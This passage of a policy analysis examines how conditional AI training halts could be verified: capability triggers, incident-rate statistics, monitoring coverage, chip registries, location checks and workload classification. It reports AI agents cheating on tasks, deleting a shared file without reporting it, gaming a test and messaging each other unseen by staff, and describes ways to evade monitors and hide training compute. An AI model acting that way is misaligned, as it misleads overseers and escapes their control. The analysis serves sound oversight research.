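Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers. In her simple model, overall progress comes from training compute and better methods, and labour and experiments contribute equally to better methods. Anthropic's illustrative figures assume that compute and methods normally contribute equally to progress. On those figures, doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute requires methods to improve three times as fast, which takes 3², or nine, times as much effective labour. The same calculation gives 1.4 times for the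 bottom of METR's range and 23 times for the top. Cotra's estimate is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but the benchmark range alone is compatible with almost any view of how much AI is helping.

METR also had evidence that outsiders can't examine. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. A conditional halt could work the same way, with a public verdict based on private evidence, but rivals would then have to trust the verifier.

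Epoch AI's and METR's findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up human researchers without being able to complete a research project alone. A trigger based on AI's ability to do research independently would not have fired in October 2026, while one based on the pace of progress might already have fired. A commitment that mentions only "automated AI research" lets the developer choose the more convenient measure.

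Neither measure is likely to get easier to apply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, November 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers may also publish a verdict without a score. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for AI research as "not reached". A verifier can't tell from this whether the model was far below the thresholds or just short of them.

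### Confirming that the result is genuine

A verifier also needs to know that the score came from the model the developer is training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective.

Hashes can connect the test to the training run. The developer would record a hash of every checkpoint on a fixed schedule, before knowing which ones the verifier will choose. The verifier would then check that the tested weights match the recorded hash and that training continued from the same weights. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A hash could show whether the weights changed between the test and the release.

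Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments to confirm that the test ran as stated. These are protected areas of a chip that can be set to run only code both sides have approved. They would keep the test questions secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the verifier. The chip could produce a signed record, or attestation, of the code and weights it used. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

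The signed record should include the tools, the compute budget, the safeguard settings and every attempt, including those the evaluators discard. Suppose a model passes 27 of 50 tasks, or 54 percent. If the developer gets five of the successful runs thrown out as technical faults, the score falls to 22 out of 45, or 49 percent. Real faults occur, as in GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so the two sides need to agree in advance on what counts as a fault. They also need to repeat the affected runs.

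It is harder to prove that the developer has no stronger checkpoint. A hash can't reveal a version that the developer never recorded. The developer could secretly copy a checkpoint, train the copy further and submit the weaker original for testing. To rule this out, the verifier has to account for the compute. If 5 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is unexplained, the developer could have spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a hidden branch. That is more than twice what the distilled model in the earlier example needed, including generating its training data.

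The verifier can also check which models the company's staff are using, since staff have little reason to work with a weaker model than the best one available. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying many claims about models and development practices. These methods are well suited to detecting a hidden checkpoint, because the people who trained it would know it exists.

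## Incident rates as a trigger

A model can become less trustworthy without any change in its capability scores. A trigger based on the incident rate, the frequency of harmful or unauthorised actions, could stop training in that case. But the rate includes only the incidents that somebody notices, and usually the developer is the one monitoring for them.

### What goes into a rate

To calculate a rate, a developer needs a definition of an incident, a severity scale, a number of runs or hours to divide by, and an estimate of the chance that an incident gets noticed.

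AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives a workable definition of one kind of incident. A model cheats if it acts outside the scope of its task, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach a goal through a shortcut that the task should not allow. AISI counts attempts as well as successes, which suits a trigger because an attempt stopped only by good security is still evidence about how the model behaves.

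Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* uses four severity levels. The site collects public reports by users of AI agents, and an AI classifier sorts them.

| Level | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 |

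Another 27 reports have no rating. A trigger that counted every report would include about 30 times as many events as one that counted only severe ones, so it could fire earlier. It would also rest on the assumption that minor incidents predict severe ones. An incident rate can't be calculated from the site's reports, since nobody knows how many runs its users completed without trouble.

Whether a trigger fires can depend on the denominator used to calculate the incident rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up 37.1 percent of all passes but only 15.4 percent of all runs. A trigger with a 20 percent threshold would fire if the rate were calculated as a share of passes, but not as a share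 of runs.

The thoroughness of the audit matters even more. Kouremetis audited all 1,518 runs in the study individually. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had suggested cheating was marginal. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models, which may explain some of the gap.

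Developers also have to decide what counts as one incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 incident that preceded the company's first training pause. A company could record that as one incident or as 1,200.

### What a clean record proves

If each run has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper bound on the incident rate at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. For example, 3,000 runs without an incident show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

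This bound assumes the monitor catches every incident. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(s × n). A monitor that catches half of all incidents doubles the bound, so 3,000 clean runs would show only that the rate is at most 0.2 percent. The table gives the number of clean runs a developer needs.

| Rate to rule out | Monitor catches all incidents | Catches half | Catches a tenth |
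|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |

To show an incident rate below 1 in 100,000, even with a perfect monitor, the developer would need about 470,000 runs if a single incident occurred, instead of 300,000 if none did.

Large developers have enough runs to put an upper bound on the rate of rare incidents. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. None reached the highest level, reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Assuming at least 10 million sessions, the upper bound on the rate of top-severity incidents would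 be 3 in 10 million if the monitor were perfect, and 3 in 100,000 if it would notice only 1 percent of scheming models.

At that pace, OpenAI could collect 300,000 sessions in four or five days. But the model keeps changing during training, so a clean record from last week's checkpoint is weak evidence about this week's. Runs of the same checkpoint are also not fully independent, because a flaw that appears in one may appear in thousands.

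The chance of noticing an incident is the hardest figure to establish. OpenAI tested a monitor for long-running sessions by replaying situations in which a model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* objects that such replays stay close to known incidents, and recommends mapping the kinds of situation an agent may face and testing across the full range.

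A verifier could also plant fake incidents in the logs. If the monitor caught 45 of 50, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably lie between 78 and 97 percent. The rate for a new kind of incident could be much lower. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI exchanged messages for months before the July incident, apparently without employees knowing.

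### Stopping after several incidents or after one

A rate trigger fires when incidents become too frequent, while a single-event trigger fires at the first incident. Suppose a developer makes 20,000 runs a week, considers 1 incident in 10,000 runs acceptable, and has a monitor that detects every incident. The acceptable rate would then produce two incidents a week on average. The table compares halting after five incidents in a week with halting after one.

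| True rate | Expected incidents a week | Chance of a halt, five-incident rule | Chance of a halt, one-incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | Almost none | 18 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 5 percent | 86 percent |
| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 37 percent | 98 percent |
| 5 in 10,000 | 10 | 97 percent | Over 99 percent |

The five-incident rule rarely stops work needlessly, but in most weeks it would miss a doubling of the incident rate. The one-incident rule misses almost nothing, but it would stop work on an acceptable model nearly every week, so it makes sense only for incidents so serious that the acceptable number is zero.

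OpenAI adopted a single-event trigger of this sort in August 2026. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI similarly tightened security when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

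The system first runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token the model generates. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers any use with tools.

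OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, although this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than updating it. If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a company's compute, the monitors would need another 6 percent. A frontier developer could spare that much, but one that is behind might be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

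False alarms are another problem. If a million runs were monitored each week and 1 in 100,000 triggered a false top-priority alert, staff would have ten false alerts to clear each week. If they couldn't resolve one of them in time, there would be one needless pause a week. This might be tolerable, because the pause applies only to the activity in question. A rule that stopped all of a company's training after each unresolved alert would be much harder to sustain.

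The rule is among the most specific that any developer has published, since it sets a time limit and specifies who must act. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem, so the activity could continue for about an hour in total. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined a critical security boundary or said what must happen before a paused activity resumes. It can also change the procedure, which it calls its "current implementation", and outsiders have no record of alerts they could use to check whether staff followed it.

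### Rates measured in tests

Independent testers have published some rates that developers can't adjust. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent.

| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
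|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5 percent |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

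The differences in incident rate between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance, but those between models ranked next to each other often could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the data can't show whether its rate is above or below a 5 percent trigger.

AISI's cheating rates on cybersecurity tasks come from 475 runs per model, which gives each rate a margin of error of about 3 points. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, so the three OpenAI models may not differ at all. These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor misses some cases. OpenAI's models may have improved since Sol, but the lower Gray Swan figures don't establish this because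 the two tests use different tasks.

None of these rates apply directly to training, because test designers fill the tasks with opportunities to cheat. If a model cheats at 5 percent of such opportunities, and one training run in 500 contains an opportunity, the rate in training is 1 in 10,000. But training also involves far more runs than testing, and at that rate 10 million runs would still produce 1,000 incidents.

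Other differences could make incident rates higher in training than in the tests. Gray Swan tests released models, which have finished their alignment training, whereas a half-trained checkpoint has not. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for cheating that the grader misses. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis found that a prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut the models' average propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but increased cheating in four of them.

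Models that recognise a test can distort these rates as well as capability scores. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, but in about 70 percent of the samples it was entirely wrong about what the test measured. A model that guesses wrongly could look worse than it is, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

A fixed threshold would also become less protective over time. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating. But it warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. A commitment would therefore have to lower the permitted rate as capabilities rise, or give more weight to severe incidents.

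### What developers have to report

California and the European Union already require some incident reports, but for much more serious events than a model cheating on a task. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
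- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* summarises the threshold for catastrophic risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages. Only the fourth kind of incident can count before anyone is hurt, so it is the most useful for a trigger. It is also the vaguest, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies.

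The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious harm and serious security breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that neither category cleanly fits an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Depends on the incident; for example, 5 days for a serious security breach and 15 for serious harm to health |
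| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's rules, reproduced by Counsel Stack, require an incident report to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state how many runs it made or monitored, so the state can't calculate a rate. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is required to publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, so a rival could not tell from it whose models caused the incidents.

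*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could give early warning, but they are too infrequent to trigger a halt.

OpenAI has begun to disclose less serious events voluntarily. After confirming the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, say the company also introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally.

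Other developers can use reports like these to learn what goes wrong and look for the same problems. But readers can't estimate how often those problems occur from six reports that the company chose, and a company that published sixty might just be more open about its problems.

### The incentive to look less

The main objection to a rate trigger is that a developer that monitors carefully will find more incidents and have to stop sooner. If two companies agree to halt when they record more than 0.8 incidents per 10,000 runs, the one that monitors more carefully could have to halt first even if incidents are equally common at both.

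| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Share of runs monitored | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| Share of incidents the monitor catches | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Recorded incidents per 10,000 runs | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Company A has to stop training, while Company B, whose models misbehave five times as often, can continue. Dividing incidents by monitored runs would raise B's figure to 2.5 and trigger a halt in this example, but B could then monitor only its safest work to lower its figure.

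The objection is correct about a rule of this form. A better rule would let a developer continue only if it has shown that its incident rate is below the limit. A developer that monitors less would then find it harder to continue. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, A would need about 33,000 clean runs. B would need 60,000 clean monitored runs out of 300,000 runs in total, but it would expect to notice about 15 incidents among the monitored ones. The monitored runs would have to be a random sample, and the verifier would have to measure the monitor's detection rate, because B would otherwise overstate it.

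Requiring a minimum level of monitoring coverage is a simpler remedy, and OpenAI's practice suggests that it is feasible. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and that other developers seemed to be doing worse. But that figure applied only to internal coding, and in August OpenAI said that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other model use involving tools. A minimum therefore has to apply to all of a developer's runs, including the custom and local setups that made up the missing 0.1 percent.

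Outside auditors could check the logs, but reading a random sample won't find rare events. If an auditor reads 3,000 of a million unflagged logs and finds nothing, the rest could still contain up to 1,000 incidents. Running a second monitor over all the logs would be better. Suppose the developer's monitor finds 40 incidents and the auditor's finds 30, with 20 in common. The auditor's monitor found half of the developer's 40, so its 30 are probably about half of the total. The total would then be around 60, of which the developer's monitor missed about 20.

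This estimate is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when they are built on similar models. OpenAI uses several monitors, including older models, partly to guard against a model hiding its own misbehavior. An auditor should ideally use a model from a different company.

Outside review has some precedent. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, independently assessed an OpenAI incident (linked in the show notes of Wilson 2026, *What I learned from cheating clankers*). That assessment covered one known event, but a rate trigger would require auditors to have continuous access. Auditors would also need legal protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation if they report a problem.

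A developer could still delete incriminating logs or never create them. Hashes would expose later changes to a log but not a missing one, so, as with hidden checkpoints, the auditor would have to account for all of the developer's compute.

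## Finding and counting the chips

Every check described so far fails if a developer has chips the verifier doesn't know about. Outside verification therefore has to start by establishing who holds AI chips and where. Chips are much easier to track than training software, which anyone can copy in minutes without leaving a trace. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.

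*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: tracking newly made chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and ensuring that monitored chips don't do forbidden work. It covers only technical feasibility, not law or politics. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Sales and manufacturing records

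The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for the next few years.

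For now, public counts rely mostly on what companies report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combined earnings reports, disclosures and analysts' estimates for five chip vendors, and in January 2026 estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a verifier could cover most of it by dealing with five companies.

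Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a specific owner and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

Sales records also fail when the buyer lies about its identity. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A verifier reading TSMC's accounts would have seen those sales, but under the wrong names. Even accurate ownership records don't show who is using the chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent theirs.

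### Chip registries

A registry would give each chip a unique identifier and record its owner, its site and every transfer. A verifier could then notice a chip that appears at two sites, or one that left the factory and never arrived anywhere. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry.

A registry that started with only new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, because capacity is growing so fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that compute capacity grows 2.6 times a year. At that rate, new chips would make up 62 percent of all capacity after one year (1 − 1/2.6) and 85 percent after two. But most of today's chips would still exist, and the registry would miss them unless their owners declared them.

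The closest thing in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free tool from 2025 that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. Even if each did the work of three H100s, they would be only about 2 percent of the January stock.

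On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location verification tool. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models covered or state a consequence for refusing.

### Location checks based on signal delay

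A registry entry can be false, so a verifier needs a way to check where a chip is. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographically signed statement of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d is at most

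d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reply arrives. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer while the chip itself has to sign.

The method would be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports making such checks compulsory, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. Either is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, as export controls require, but not neighbouring data centres. A location check also can't show who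 is using the chip over the internet.

The weakest point is the chip's secret signing key. Someone who extracts it can put it in an ordinary server near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. This method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

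Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already uses signal delay along with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, but Nvidia says the signed reports that its tool relies on work only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

### The Chip Security Act

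A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a signal-delay check or a periodic on-site audit.

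The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for newer chips.

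*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill was not yet law.

Even if the bill passes, it will do little to verify a halt by American developers, because it covers only chips that leave the country. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A verifier would need a separate rule for those chips.

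### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately, since inspectors need only permission to enter, not new technology. Nvidia already checks some customers' sites after delivery, but it does this for export compliance, not on behalf of a rival or a foreign government.

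Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company has secretly moved 8,000 of the 100,000 chips it declared at a site, a random sample of 36 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.92³⁶). If the same 8,000 come from a declared stock of a million, inspectors need to sample about 373 for the same chance.

Inspections work only if the company can't prepare for them. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. A company with several sites could also show the same chips twice, unless inspectors visit all the sites at once or compare serial numbers. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find an undeclared one. They would need the right to inspect other buildings when they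 have grounds for suspicion, and some evidence for choosing which ones.

### Satellites and electricity records

The most visible part of a large data centre is its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and typically has rows of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have even one cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

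Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites that hold 15 percent of the chips it counts, although it looked only for large sites.

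There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays the same day and night, as a data centre's does, but smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in the utility's records.

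All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers can't rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect a site near the top of that range to be hard to conceal.

### Whistleblowers

People who build or run a hidden site may report it, and can also explain what the chips are for, which a satellite image can't show. If each of 50 people who know about a site has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful where a government punishes leaks.

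California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers at AI developers, but it would not help a technician at a secret site in another country. An international agreement would have to offer safe ways to report, and probably money or asylum.

### How many hidden chips would be enough

A developer would need about 8,000 undeclared H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, assuming 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

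A hidden site with about 8,000 H100s would draw about 8 MW at 1 kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server. That is just under the limit for reliable satellite detection. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the global stock in January needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the hidden site would draw between 5 and 6 MW.

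Eight thousand chips are about 0.05 percent of the January stock. If the stock grows at Li's rate from January, it will reach about 39 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 8,000 chips will be 0.02 percent of it. The table shows what smaller runs would take.

| Run completed in one year | H100s needed | Power | Share of January 2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW | 0.05 percent |
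| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW | 0.005 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW | 0.0005 percent |

No count of the world's chips is nearly accurate enough to rule out hidden training runs. A million chips may remain unaccounted for. If they are as fast as H100s, they could complete about 125 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Most of them are probably used for ordinary work, but no one can confirm that from the records.

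Cheating is harder to hide during a short halt because the developer needs more chips to finish in time. To finish the same run within three months, the developer would need 32,000 chips and 32 MW, well above the satellite limit. A halt of a year or more gives a cheating developer time to use a smaller site, and it gives algorithms time to improve. If efficiency rises threefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that takes 8,000 chips today will take about 2,700 next year.

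### Smuggled chips, old chips and small sites

A developer could get 8,000 chips by smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. In March, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the full $2.5 billion was servers, at an assumed $40,000 per chip, they would contain about 62,500 chips, enough for nearly eight of the hidden runs.

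Older chips lack the security features that remote checks need, and many changed hands before anyone thought of a registry. But they are slower and less efficient, so the same run would take about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, and roughly twice the power. That puts the site back above 10 MW.

The developer could avoid that by spreading the run over many small sites. This is impractical with ordinary training because the chips have to combine their results after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, each site would have to send about 800 gigabytes each time, which takes 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a step takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

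Low-bandwidth methods reduce the waiting by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining them every 500 steps adds only about 13 percent to the running time. That figure doesn't include the extra compute a hidden developer would need because the model learns less well when the copies drift apart.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart already thought that groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together, and they expected progress in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. They would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on searching for secret buildings, and they think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

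Memory limits how small the sites can be. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so one copy of the 400-billion-parameter model takes 6.4 terabytes, or at least 80 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 8,000 chips could occupy up to 100 sites, each about the size of a shipping container. Satellites would not identify them, but the developer would need staff, power contracts and deliveries at each one. If each site has three staff, each with the same 2 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports within a year is over 99 percent, unless most of them believe they are working for an ordinary cloud company.

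## Checking what the chips are computing

A verifier who has located a developer's chips still has to find out what the chips are computing. The same chips can serve customers or train the next model, and the developer can quickly switch them between the two. Inspecting the code, training data and model weights would settle the question, but companies keep these secret from competitors, and states would keep them secret from rivals.

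*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification at known data centres into two parts. The verifier must confirm that the declared work took place and followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Most methods help mainly with one part, so a workable scheme has to combine several.

### Recognising training by its power draw

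Workload classification means using outside signals to tell whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Training produces a regular pattern in power draw, which rises and falls as the chips compute, exchange results and update the model's weights in each step. The verifier learns what kind of work is under way without seeing any code or data.

The easiest signals to collect come from sensors already in the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each disguise after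 leaving that disguise out of its training data. The detection rate was below 90 percent for five of the disguises, and 43 percent for the one that was hardest to detect. The method also fails if the chips' owner can falsify the readings, and nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant monitoring that would prevent this.

A verifier can avoid that problem by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a 100-day run would take between 139 and 326 days. In the disguise that was hardest to detect, they trained only a small add-on to the model and hid the updates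 among ordinary inference. They detected this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time after adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update.

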